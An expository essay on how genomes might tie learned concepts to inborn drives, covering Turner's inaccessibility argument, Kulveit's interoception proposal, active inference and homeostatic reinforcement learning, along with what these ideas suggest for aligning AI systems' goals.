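# Tying learned world models to inborn drives through bodily signals: what brains do, and whether AI could copy it

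## How can genes give goals to a brain whose knowledge they cannot foresee?

Animals are born with some goals but very little knowledge of how to reach them. A hardwired drive is an inborn circuit that treats some states, such as low blood sugar, as bad and others as good. A world model is what a brain or an AI system has learned about how things are and what follows from what. Binding is the link through which a learned concept engages a hardwired drive, so that an animal with low blood sugar looks for things it has learned to recognise as food. Neuroscientists don't yet know how binding works. AI alignment researchers ask the same question because people who train large models face a similar difficulty. They choose the training procedure, but not where or how the model will store what it learns.

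A rat has to want food, or it will die before it breeds. But its food may be grain in a barn, pellets in a laboratory or scraps behind a restaurant, and no gene describes any of these. Some group of neurons will come to represent the food the rat finds, and which neurons they are depends on how its brain grows and what it encounters. Even the link between needing food and eating enough seems to take some experience. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes findings on young rats that went without food for the first time. When they could eat again, they ate much less than they needed to make up the deficit, and less even than they needed to maintain themselves, but they quickly learned to eat more.

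Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a human example of this puzzle in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He imagined feeling ashamed on hearing that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had listened to the podcast and found his own theory badly described. The capacity for shame is presumably inborn, but the genome contains nothing about podcasts or LeCun.

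Alignment here means a match between what a learned model pursues and what an earlier process, such as natural selection or a company's training run, selected for, whether or not the match benefits anyone. In November 2025 Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, who leads the AI company SSI, that the brain might be an example of successful alignment. In Patel's account, the brainstem carries a directive to mate with someone successful, the cortex works out what success means in the modern world, and the directive still holds. Sutskever found this mysterious. Genes can easily produce a desire for food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and the nose has sensors for it, but the body has no sensor for good standing in society.

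### Turner's inaccessibility argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, described the difficulty in a 2022 essay. In his example, an engineer wants an AI to value trees and plans to write a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) that counts the trees in the AI's world model. Even if the AI will learn a concept of a tree much like a person's, the engineer cannot write the counting program before training, because nobody can predict which of the network's circuits will hold the concept or how they will encode it. In Turner's terms, the concept is inaccessible information to the engineer.

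Turner compares the genome's position to the engineer's. The human world model is probably in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which probably starts with more or less random connections and learns from scratch. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person, let alone the particular cells that encode "death". So genes cannot specify a circuit that fires exactly when a person is thinking about death. Turner infers the same for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, gaining power and another person's higher status.

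Unlike learned concepts, the cells that carry signals out of the retina lie in a predictable place in every member of the species, so genes could wire a crude detector of cute faces to them and have it trigger reward. Turner concludes that genes hardwire fairly simple things: detectors of this kind, the general layout of the learning system, the machinery of reward and prediction, and settings that govern how each region learns. These are simple in much the same sense that the code for a machine-learning experiment is simple compared with the network it trains. On this account, genes still shape an adult's concepts, but indirectly, as a programmer shapes a trained network by choosing the data and the algorithm.

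Turner lists three ways out, at least one of which must be true:

1. The problem is soluble, and the genome solved it.
2. The genome solved it in some way that AI engineers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address the great majority of interesting human thoughts.

Turner argues for the third, that no solution exists. Either the first or the third would matter a good deal for AI. The first would give engineers a useful technique to copy. If the third is right, most people come to care about others without a solution, which suggests that engineers might also manage with indirect methods.

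Brains resemble one another, but Turner argues that genes still couldn't rely on directing a circuit to the spot where the concept of a person usually forms. People born blind develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would find the wrong thing there, yet they still care about other people. Sutskever, who had considered the same fixed-location idea, told Patel about stronger evidence against it. Children who lose half the brain to surgery still end up with all the usual regions in the remaining hemisphere.

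These cases are stronger evidence against a circuit that looks in a fixed place than against one that searches by example. In the discussion under Turner's essay, one respondent imagined a genome that encodes the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and attaches a drive to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. Turner thought such schemes were possible in principle but unlikely to work in practice. Another respondent pointed to imprinting, in which a young chick attaches itself to any large moving thing that stays nearby, usually a parent. Turner replied that imprinting relies on features that the eyes pick up directly, so it doesn't involve inaccessible information. Chicks also mistakenly imprint on people and gliders, which fits his explanation.

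Turner at first put the chance that evolution had found some workaround at less than 4 per cent. This estimate rose to about 8 per cent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, fell to 3 per cent in August 2022 and rose to 30 per cent in October 2024. The last change was due to gradient routing, a way of training an artificial network so that what it learns from chosen data ends up in a chosen part of the network. Turner says it is unclear whether genes can do something like this to the cortex, but if they can, some learned concepts would have roughly predictable locations.

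### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Turner had left out most of the history. Genomes had solved hard problems of regulation long before any animal had a cortex. A single fertilised cell reliably develops into an elephant of something like a quadrillion cells. Organisms without a single neuron find food, avoid danger and reproduce. Machinery that can do this already contains goals, in the sense that it corrects departures from target states. By the time brains with rich predictive models appeared, Kulveit argues, many or most of the goals that matter for natural selection were already in place and working, often in the body outside the brain.

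The genome then only had to connect the new model to the old regulators, without locating "food" or "danger" inside it. The connection ran through interoception, the sensing and modelling of the body's internal state, such as hunger, heartbeat or nausea. The learning brain receives the variables that the older systems control as one more sense. The genome fixes preferred values for some of these variables, so that the brain treats "not hungry" as the state to be in. Theorists of active inference, the school of neuroscience on which Kulveit draws, call this a prior preference. The older machinery largely defines what hunger is, and the brain learns which things in the world change the hunger signal and builds concepts and plans around them.

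Kulveit uses the example of a lion. When the high-level model recognises the lion, it triggers a response in lower systems tied to the body, which release chemicals. The resulting change in the body is then sensed and becomes part of the model of the scene. In a later comment, Kulveit adds that the higher levels learn partly by predicting interoceptive signals, so the concepts they form are already connected to the old drives and little separate binding is needed. Kulveit says anyone can check this by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing the body's reaction.

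Much of Turner's argument still holds, because Kulveit claims only that genes need not find the lion neurons, not that they can. The body's signals enter the brain at places as predictable as the retina's, and they arrive after a great deal of processing, so a simple inborn connection can carry the output of a complicated system. This weakens the inference from "genes can only hardwire simple detectors" to "genes can only specify simple goals". Whether it gives the genome access to a learned concept is partly a matter of definition, and Kulveit is unsure whether to count it as direct or indirect. A more substantial gap is how the brain learns to connect recognising a lion with the response to predators rather than, say, the response to rotten meat. Kulveit's comments only sketch an answer.

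This is an untested proposal, made in a few paragraphs on a forum. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older control circuits, but asked whether anyone knows that genes reach abstract concepts this way, and on what evidence. Turner also doubted that bodily variables make love for one's family any easier to explain. The example of the armed stranger doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it shows only that a thought can cause a bodily reaction. Nearly every theory of learned fear would predict that, including one in which the only inborn parts are a few simple responses to pain and loud noise.

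### Homeostasis and allostasis

The closest scholarly counterpart to Kulveit's proposal is *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference*, by Pezzulo, Parr and Friston. They argue that planning and imagination evolved gradually from simple regulatory loops that early animals already had. The simplest of these loops performs homeostasis, keeping bodily variables within safe limits by correcting errors. Their model of it has a temperature sensor, a belief about body temperature and a fixed target of 37 degrees. When sunlight warms the animal, the sensor reading differs from the model's prediction, and the mismatch makes blood vessels widen until the body has cooled.

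Allostasis keeps the same variables within limits by acting before an error arises. Pezzulo and colleagues produce it by adding a light sensor and a predictive link from sunrise to later heat, so the vessels widen at first light, while the body is still cool. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in a cover story for the Association for Psychological Science, likens allostasis to managing a budget of glucose, water and salt.

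The sunrise matters to this animal only because heat follows it. This is already a small case of binding, in which a fact about the outside world has come to engage a bodily target. The same error can also trigger responses that range from simple to sophisticated. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the body releases a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and a person on a hot beach may also rent an umbrella or buy an ice cream. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that evolution produced the more sophisticated responses by duplicating the basic loops for different behaviours, giving some of them separate representations of past and future, and arranging others in levels that track slower and faster events.

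They offer this as a formal sketch of how brains could have evolved, with modest direct evidence. In one experiment they discuss, zebrafish in a virtual tank had to swim from a blue zone into a red one to escape an electric shock. In a third of the fish, a group of forebrain neurons registered the difference between the backward drift of the scenery that swimming should produce and the drift the fish saw. Those fish were better at avoiding the shock. When the experimenters stopped the scenery from responding to swimming, the fish kept beating their tails, plausibly because the error never went away. So a small vertebrate brain does seem to steer by correcting prediction errors, but these errors were visual, and the experiment doesn't show whether bodily signals play the role Kulveit proposes.

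### From the body to the brain

Information about the body reaches the brain through the blood and nerves. Organs release hormones into the bloodstream. The immune system also signals infection and inflammation, and *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* lists effects ranging from cardiovascular reflexes to social isolation. A barrier keeps most blood-borne substances out of the brain, but a few small regions lack it. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, describe one that detects toxins and may trigger vomiting, and another that senses salt in the blood and signals the hypothalamus to adjust the kidneys. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates temperature, hunger, thirst and much else. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes groups it with the brainstem as the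 "steering subsystem", the inborn part of the brain that supplies drives.

The main nerve is the vagus, which runs between the brainstem and the heart, lungs, stomach, intestines and liver. Most of its fibres carry signals towards the brain. Singer and Damasio put the share at 80 per cent, and *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* gives a range of 75 to 90. Sensor cells in the gut lining pass the nerve information about nutrients and stretch (Monti and Aglioti, 2026, *The Mind From Within*), and other fibres carry signals about blood pressure and breathing. Most of these incoming fibres end in one cluster of brainstem cells, the nucleus of the solitary tract. *The physiology, anatomy and stimulation of the vagus nerve in epilepsy* traces the path from there through a second brainstem relay to the hypothalamus, to the amygdala, which plays a large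 part in learning about threats, and to the front of the insula, a fold of cortex that receives and predicts signals from the body. Some signals from the heart and airways travel up the spinal cord instead.

This anatomy supplies what Kulveit's proposal most needs: entry points that stay in the same place from one animal to the next, and a path from them to both the inborn regulators and the learning cortex. The existence of a path does not show that it carries goals. Research on the gut comes slightly closer to showing this. *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* reports that interoceptive signals influence which foods an animal prefers and how rewarding it finds particular nutrients, as well as when it stops eating.

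Kulveit's proposal does not depend on whether the animal feels any of this. Singer and Damasio hold that feelings such as hunger and thirst are spontaneously conscious and form the foundation of consciousness, whereas the gut research describes interoceptive signals that reach the brain without entering awareness.

### What "older" means

Talk of old regulators and a new learning brain brings to mind Paul MacLean's theory of the triune brain, which neurobiologists gave up long ago. MacLean held that the human forebrain keeps three formations, one from reptiles, one from early mammals and one from recent mammals, and that each works like a separate computer with its own intelligence and memory. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes his description and rejects the model as outdated and inaccurate. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) made the same case to fellow psychologists in *Your Brain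 Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, because introductory textbooks still taught that evolution laid newer structures over older ones and that the newer ones brought complex abilities. They write that people who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject this view.

The main parts of the vertebrate brain are all very old. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors split early from those of other living vertebrates, also have a forebrain, a midbrain and a hindbrain. *A lamprey neural cell type atlas* dates the major divisions to common ancestors of the vertebrates, roughly 515 to 645 million years ago. Jawless vertebrates even have simple cortex-like structures, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. Lineages differ in how far each part has changed. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes a shared blueprint whose regions can evolve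 separately, so a species that depends on sharp sight may have a much altered retina. The rat's cortex has changed a great deal since the ancestors of rats and lampreys split, and its hypothalamus has had just as long to change.

Most of Kulveit's proposal holds, but its wording needs a correction. Evolution probably didn't finish the regulators before connecting a cortex to them. Forerunners of both existed together in early vertebrates, and the connections between them evolved along with them. The regulators are still "older" in function, because organisms regulated themselves before any had an elaborate world model, and plants still do so without a brain. The gradual account in Pezzulo and colleagues fits this history better, since each complex loop inherits and extends a simpler one. It also makes the genome's task look easier than it does in Turner's essay, because a learner that evolved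 from a temperature regulator already had something to pursue.

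## How could a prediction work as a drive?

Kulveit's proposal depends on the genome fixing what the brain expects its body to be like. The idea comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and works to reduce prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual inputs. This looks like a theory of perception, and it isn't obvious why reducing prediction error should make an animal want anything. A weather forecaster also tries to reduce prediction error, but does so by improving forecasts, not by changing the weather.

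Suppose a brain expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and its sensors read 36. It can remove the error by lowering the expectation to 36, as it would in ordinary perception, or by shivering or fetching a coat until the sensors read 37. Active inference is the branch of predictive processing in which action makes predictions come true. If the brain cannot revise the expectation, it has to act to remove the error, so "I am warm" works as a drive to keep warm. "I am fed" would do the same for hunger. A circuit in the hypothalamus that responds whenever body temperature departs from 37 degrees counts as an expectation in this sense, even though it isn't a thought.

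### When to revise and when to act

Revising an expectation is usually easier than finding food, so something has to stop the brain from doing it. In active inference this is the job of precision, the weight given to a prediction or signal, equal to one over its variance. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, worked through the arithmetic for a single bodily reflex. They begin with perception, in which each new estimate is a compromise between the old estimate and the latest reading:

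new estimate = old estimate + [sensor precision ÷ (estimate precision + sensor precision)] × (reading − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 37, the reading is 36 and both have a precision of 4, the new estimate is 36.5. If the old estimate has a precision of 96 and the reading still has a precision of 4, the new estimate is 36.96.

To turn this into a reflex, Stephan and colleagues hold the estimate still whatever the sensors report, and let the same error change the body instead. For temperature, the body then moves so as to reduce a penalty:

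penalty = (o − 37)² / 2s²

Here o is the observed temperature and s is the standard deviation of the expectation, which measures how far the body can stray from 37 degrees before the penalty grows large. For a bell curve, the formula is the part of the surprise (the negative logarithm of an observation's probability) that depends on o. The precision of the expectation, which is higher when s is smaller, sets the strength of the drive. At 36 degrees the penalty is 2 if s is 0.5, and 0.125 if s is 2. The same one-degree error therefore counts sixteen times as much under the narrower expectation, and the corrective push, which follows the slope of the penalty, is also sixteen times as strong.

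The expected range must be very narrow for a vital quantity such as blood oxygen, but it can be wider for blood pressure. Stephan and colleagues suppose that hardwired circuits in the hypothalamus, brainstem and spinal cord hold these expectations, and that natural selection shaped them according to how well they kept animals alive.

The same mechanism produces allostasis if the set point can move temporarily. In their simulation, an invented bodily variable has a set point of 1 and a precision of 1. After a disturbance of 1.5, the reflex returns the variable to its set point. Higher levels of the brain, which the simulation leaves out, then forecast another disturbance in a known direction, and the set point moves the opposite way, from 1 to 2. Nothing has disturbed the body yet, but the variable is now below its set point, so the reflex raises it to 2. When the disturbance arrives, the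 variable stays far from the danger threshold. Later the brain forecasts a disturbance but not its direction, so moving the set point could make things worse. Instead, the precision rises from 1 to 4, which makes the reflex respond faster to a disturbance in either direction but also react more to sensor noise.

In both cases the forecast changes only the target or its weight, and the old reflex supplies the action. Similarly, a person might drink before becoming dehydrated because the brain has temporarily changed the blood concentration it expects. The genome would then have less to specify, since learned forecasts would need only a connection to the set points. But it also means the set points are not completely fixed, and something has to limit how far learning can move them. Stephan and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which a lower set point, such as the one for blood pressure, shifts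 to protect a higher one, such as keeping the body intact.

### From a reflex to a plan

No reflex can find a meal, and muscles cannot act on blood sugar directly. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) points out that glucose changes minutes or hours after eating, too late for the glucose error to guide the hand and jaw. It proposes that the animal uses a learned model to connect eating with its later effects. In this model, a burger in the mouth predicts a full stomach and, later, more glucose in the blood. The animal can then treat "I am not eating" as an error to correct now, rather than face a glucose error later. To correct it, the brain sends predictions about the limbs to the spinal cord, where reflexes contract the muscles until the limbs match the predictions.

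To choose between plans, an active inference agent scores each one by its expected free energy and favours the lowest score. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies the method to household energy use, gives a compact formula. With x for the hidden state, it is:

G(π) = KL[ q(o | π) ‖ p(o | C) ] + E[ H( p(o | x) ) ]

- π is a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, and G(π) is its expected free energy.
- o is an observation, such as a hunger signal, and x is the state of the body or world that causes it.
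- q(o | π) is the agent's forecast of how probable each observation is if it follows the plan.
- p(o | C) is the prior preference, the probability that each observation would have if things went as they should. C stands for the agent's preferences.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Here it measures the risk, or how far the agent expects to end up from what it prefers.
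- p(o | x) is the probability of each observation in a given state, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out those probabilities are. E averages this over the states the agent expects the plan to bring about. The result is the ambiguity, or how unclear the agent's observations are likely to be.

Suppose an animal can observe only two things, being fed and being hungry, and its prior preference assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It forecasts an 80 per cent chance of being fed if it forages and a 10 per cent chance if it stays in its burrow. If it can always tell whether it is fed, ambiguity is zero, and the risk is about 0.04 for foraging and 1.76 for staying, so it forages. Staying scores badly because its forecast differs from the preference, even though that forecast may be perfectly accurate. If the animal could revise the preference to 0.1 and 0.9, the risk of staying in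 the burrow would fall to zero, and it would stay there and starve without registering any error.

Ambiguity gives an agent a reason to seek information. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), ambiguity draws a simulated agent towards places where food may be, because the agent can best find out the state of its environment there.

*EcoNet* also rewrites the formula so that the best plan has the highest sum of expected utility and expected information gain, with the logarithm of p(o | C) serving as the utility. For body temperature, this utility is the earlier penalty with its sign reversed, plus a constant, which makes the scheme close to learning from reward.

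Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid little attention to where the prior preference comes from. Someone usually has to specify it in advance, because these agents generally cannot learn what they should do. To test how much the choice matters, Torresan and colleagues compared simulated agents that were identical except for their preferences. Each agent had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Agents given one exact square to prefer at every step all reached the corner in every episode from the eighth of 200 onwards. Agents given only a final goal took longer and kept making mistakes, but they eventually discovered all six routes, so they might cope better if something blocked one of them.

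### Which parts of the cortex predict the body

Barrett and the neuroscientist Kyle Simmons proposed, largely from tracing studies in macaques, that areas of the cortex without a full fourth layer of cells issue predictions about the body. Most of the cortex has six layers, and in sensory areas a well-developed fourth layer amplifies incoming signals and spreads them to the layers above and below. The areas that lack a full fourth layer include the anterior cingulate cortex, the rear parts of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, and the lowest part of the front of the insula. In their account, the predictions travel down through the hypothalamus and brainstem to the spinal cord, where they adjust the heart, hormones and immune system. A copy goes to the middle and back of the insula and sets up a pattern of activity that represents how the body should feel as a result.

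Signals from the organs arrive in the middle and back of the insula, which do have a developed fourth layer. Cells there compute the difference between the predicted and actual signals and send this error back to the areas that made the prediction. Those areas can then send new instructions to the body, change the prediction, or give less weight to the incoming signals.

Barrett and Simmons argue that the brain areas that issue predictions respond only weakly to prediction errors, because these areas lack the cortical layer that would amplify the errors and signals from the organs are noisy. If so, bodily feelings consist largely of predictions, which the actual state of the body only keeps in check. They cite brain scans in which pictures of food evoked less activity in the middle of the insula when blood glucose was higher, while the response at the front of the insula stayed the same.

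The scans are consistent with a front insula that holds its predictions steady, but the argument rests mainly on the arrangement of cell layers, which is indirect evidence about what the cells compute. The model also explains slow-changing predictions better than inborn ones. In Barrett and Simmons's account, the cortex bases its predictions on past experience, so even those that change slowly are learned. If the brain has expectations that it cannot revise at all, they are more likely to be in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Stephan and colleagues place their set points.

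### Separating the model from the target

Barrett later gave a different account with Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control* (2022). Interoception is only the model, which estimates the body's state, and allostasis is the control, which moves the body towards a target state. The account draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system on a desired course, to distinguish two kinds of error. Prediction error is the difference between a measurement and what the model predicted, and it corrects the model. Control error is the difference between the estimated state and the target, and it drives action.

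Sennesh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game of dodgeball. A player who sees the ball coming but can't move fast enough isn't surprised when it hits, but has still failed to avoid it. A player who catches the ball only because they happened to be standing in the right place predicted poorly but still got the result they wanted. Hunger in an empty burrow is like the first case, because the animal can expect to be hungry and still need food.

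Sennesh and colleagues also give up the fixed set point. They class several active inference models, including the one by Pezzulo and colleagues, as "predictive homeostasis", because these models anticipate trouble but still steer towards constant values. Real bodies regulate more flexibly. At rest, a reflex slows the heart when blood pressure rises. During exercise both must rise together, so the brain shifts the whole curve that relates one to the other. Blood glucose doesn't seem to have a fixed set point either. The hormone glucagon raises it and insulin lowers it. Mathematical modelling suggests that glucagon responds most sharply at about 3.0 millimoles per litre and insulin at about 8.6, close to the limits of the normal range. Between those levels glucose can settle almost anywhere. In their model, the target is to keep the body in a state where its regulating processes can best respond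 to the next disturbance.

If this is right, the genome may need to specify less in the brain than the set-point account suggests. By building a pancreas that responds at certain glucose levels, it has already specified much of what a good glucose level is. This fits Kulveit's claim that regulators in the body largely define the goals. The brain would still have to learn or inherit an estimate of how those regulators respond, and it's an open question how it works out which process regulates which resource. Sennesh and colleagues have not mapped their model onto particular brain areas, but they do say that their formula for the target would be wrong if an unlearned reward turned out to depend directly on the level of a resource such as glucose, rather than on the processes that regulate it. They also accept that their model may count as a kind of active inference, since it too expresses targets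 as probability distributions.

### The dark room problem

If the brain's basic aim is to reduce prediction error, an animal that finds a dark, silent, empty room should stay there, because few places are more predictable. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, use this puzzle to ask whether predictive processing can explain motivation at all. Saying that the animal would get hungry and leave doesn't solve the puzzle, because the animal could predict its hunger without being moved by it. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagined lying with his eyes shut and easily predicting what would happen: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

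Curiosity is another possible answer, since an animal that explores makes more errors now but may predict better later. Sun and Firestone doubt that curiosity explains dancing, riding rollercoasters or giving to charity. Friston answers that a dark room is surprising, because animals don't expect to be in one. Sun and Firestone grant that this would get the animal out of the room, but they worry that the same reasoning could explain any behaviour, so that none could count against the theory. For example, people would dance because they predict that they won't stay still. They compare this reasoning to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement", used in this way, explains nothing.

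Sun and Firestone also question whether an expectation specific enough to guide action could be unrevisable. "I won't die of thirst" is too vague. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is specific enough, but people revise it when the water is unsafe or they are keeping a religious fast. These exceptions can't all be inborn, because people have to learn about fasts.

This argument is stronger against expectations about behaviour than against expectations about the body. People who are fasting still get thirsty because their blood is more concentrated than the hypothalamus's set point, which the fast hasn't changed. They don't drink because another goal outweighs their thirst. The set point is for blood concentration rather than drinking, so it needs no list of exceptions.

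*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, likewise bases its reply on expectations about the body. Some of these, they write, are inborn and have high precision from the start. The brain keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this unwarranted optimism drives the animal to forage. Other expectations gain precision through habit, or from parents and peers, and can for a time outweigh hunger, as they do in hunger strikers. Expectations can also weaken. A child who expects to be brilliant at maths and turns out not to be may revise the expectation instead of working harder, so that what had functioned as a goal becomes an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues conclude that goals and beliefs are essentially the same kind of thing, predictions that vary in how easily evidence changes them.

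The theory's defenders deny that it is trivial. They argue that once a theorist has specified an animal's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the theory should predict what the animal will do. They add that traditional explanations are just as circular if they amount to saying that people give to charity because they want to.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, raises a separate objection about speed. An animal needs to react to a lion at once, but a system that works by correcting errors may need many rounds to reach the right answer. Klein imagines opening the front door and seeing an elephant. If the error signal says only that the brain's guess was wrong, the brain must keep guessing. If the signal specifies exactly how the guess differs from the elephant, it carries enough information to describe the elephant, and the brain might as well have sent that description in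 the first place. Klein accepts that error correction works well for some tasks, such as controlling movement, but argues that a theory's mathematical fit to behaviour doesn't show that it has found the mechanism. The objection matters less for body temperature or salt balance, which change slowly, than for the claim that all motivation works this way.

### Is this a drive under another name?

Yon, Heyes and Press argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that an explanation of behaviour has to keep beliefs and desires apart. Beliefs ought to change to fit the world, whereas desires lead an animal to change the world. A single prediction can't do both, because giving it more weight means giving less weight to the evidence against it. If a prediction drove the movement, someone reaching for a mug would have to predict that their hand was already there and discount the signals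 showing that it wasn't. Yet people can follow the hand's progress and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also mention people with addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel compelled to take it.

Temperature raises the same difficulty. An animal whose only estimate of its temperature was stuck at 37 degrees could still shiver, because the raw sensor reading would differ from the estimate. But it couldn't plan around being cold, since nothing in its world model would represent its being cold.

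The formula for expected free energy avoids this problem by using one distribution for the forecast, q(o | π), which changes with evidence, and another for the preference, p(o | C), which does not. Torresan and colleagues describe the gap between them as the contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) also has a "preference prior" separate from its model of the world. This is effectively the distinction between belief and desire that Yon and colleagues want to keep, and they had suggested that models which predict the future could restore it.

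The reply from Van de Cruys and colleagues explains how an expectation can move an animal. If evidence can't change the expectation, the animal has to act to remove the error. But the reply doesn't explain motivation in terms of something more basic, because an inborn expectation that evidence can't change, set to what the animal needs rather than to what usually happens, is a hardwired drive. The aim of reducing prediction error doesn't itself favour a body temperature of 37 degrees over 20, or being fed over being hungry. Natural selection has to supply that preference, just as it would have to supply a drive.

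The new description is still useful because it puts cold, thirst and hunger on a common scale, weighted by precision. It also shows how learned knowledge could serve an inborn drive. Once a world model can forecast bodily signals, the animal can score any plan by its effects on the body, including plans that involve burgers, fridges and restaurants.

Whether the account is trivial depends on how theorists choose the preferences. Physiologists can measure the temperature or blood concentration that an animal defends, then test whether the animal's behaviour follows from that value. But Sun and Firestone also quote a paper co-written by Friston that credits the brain with a prior that "brains don't like to be alone". Without an independent measure of that prior, the only evidence for it is the behaviour it is meant to explain. For food, water and warmth, Kulveit's proposal can rely on preferences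 that physiologists can measure. It needs a target that learning cannot rewrite and an estimate of the body's state that learning keeps accurate, and a difference between the two must lead to action. It doesn't need beliefs and desires to be the same thing.

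## How could an inborn reward circuit steer a learned model?

The main rival to the prediction account treats beliefs and desires as separate. In this view, a drive is an inborn circuit that scores what happens to the animal, and this score is the reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Reinforcement learning explains how behaviour adapts to a given reward, but something else has to determine what counts as rewarding.

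In animals, natural selection has to determine what counts as a reward, and a fixed list wouldn't work because food is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a definition of reward that depends on the state of the body. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the drive is the distance between the body's current state and its set point, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive.

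### Reward as a fall in drive

Suppose the body regulates a single store of energy with a set point of 100, and the drive is the squared distance from it:

drive = (100 − level)²

reward = drive before − drive after

If a meal raises the level by 10, its reward depends on when the animal eats it:

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
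| 95 | 105 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Under the same rule, the same food can be good, neutral or bad, depending on the animal's current level. Squaring the distance also makes the animal cautious. At a level of 80, a guaranteed meal of 10 earns a reward of 300, while an even chance of getting 20 or nothing earns only 200 on average.

For several bodily variables, Keramati and Gutkin give a general formula:

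D = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of each variable and h*ᵢ is its set point. The example above uses n = 2 and m = 1, so thirst has no effect on the value of food. Real needs compete, and Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Their formula produces such competition when n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the meal at level 80 still gives a reward of 300 if food is the only need. If the animal's water is also 30 below its set point, the same meal gives about 79.

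An animal that collects as much of this reward as possible will also keep its body stable, but only if it values early rewards more than late ones. Suppose an animal at 80 can eat a meal of 10 now, or fast until it reaches 70 and then eat a meal of 20. Both plans end at 90. Fasting costs 500 and the larger meal then earns 800, so each plan earns 300 in total, even though one of them takes the animal further from its set point. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, the plan that includes fasting earns only 220. Over an unlimited future, with γ for the share of value that a reward keeps at each step, the algebra gives:

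total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive from then on

The animal can't change its starting drive, so it can get more reward only by keeping its later drive low. If γ is 1, the total reward depends only on the animal's starting and final drive, so the animal has no reason to avoid dangerous states in between.

### Acting early and judging by taste

The idea that reward comes from reducing a drive is older than this mathematics. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed it in the 1940s, and it dominated the study of motivation for about two decades before critics found things it couldn't explain. Animals eat and drink before they have any deficit. Money motivates people, though it doesn't itself satisfy hunger. Nutrients delivered straight into a vein reduce the need for food, yet animals don't find them rewarding.

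Adding a learning algorithm explains why money is rewarding, because learning passes value from food back to whatever reliably leads to food. It also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue then came without alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Stephan and colleagues would explain this by a set point that moves when the brain predicts a disturbance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the result in a simulation with a fixed set point. The simulated animal learned to warm up at the cue because this reduced its total deviation from the set point over the following day. Anticipation is therefore not evidence that learning can change set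 points.

To explain the result with nutrients in the vein, they suppose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a food will do to the body, then calculates the reward from this estimate. An animal can't taste or smell what goes straight into a vein, so the estimated benefit and the reward are both effectively zero. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not a key that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs, so it was the taste that made pecking rewarding. When the water came by both routes, the total amount determined when the animals stopped, because the water itself ended their thirst. A reward based on estimated benefit would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes nutritious but has no nutrients.

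Animals also seem to learn from the body's later signals. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) highlights a study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. The study also identified a pathway that carries information about fluid balance from the hypothalamus to dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Bursts of activity in these neurons resemble the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, the signal many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from.

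Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues tested the theory against such bursts in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023). They tuned simulated rats to match how real rats that lacked salt chose between two salty solutions. The simulated rats then reproduced dopamine responses to the taste of salt, which grow when the animal needs salt and shrink once it has had enough. This is encouraging, but the tuning relied on a single behavioural score, and Gutkin co-wrote all three papers.

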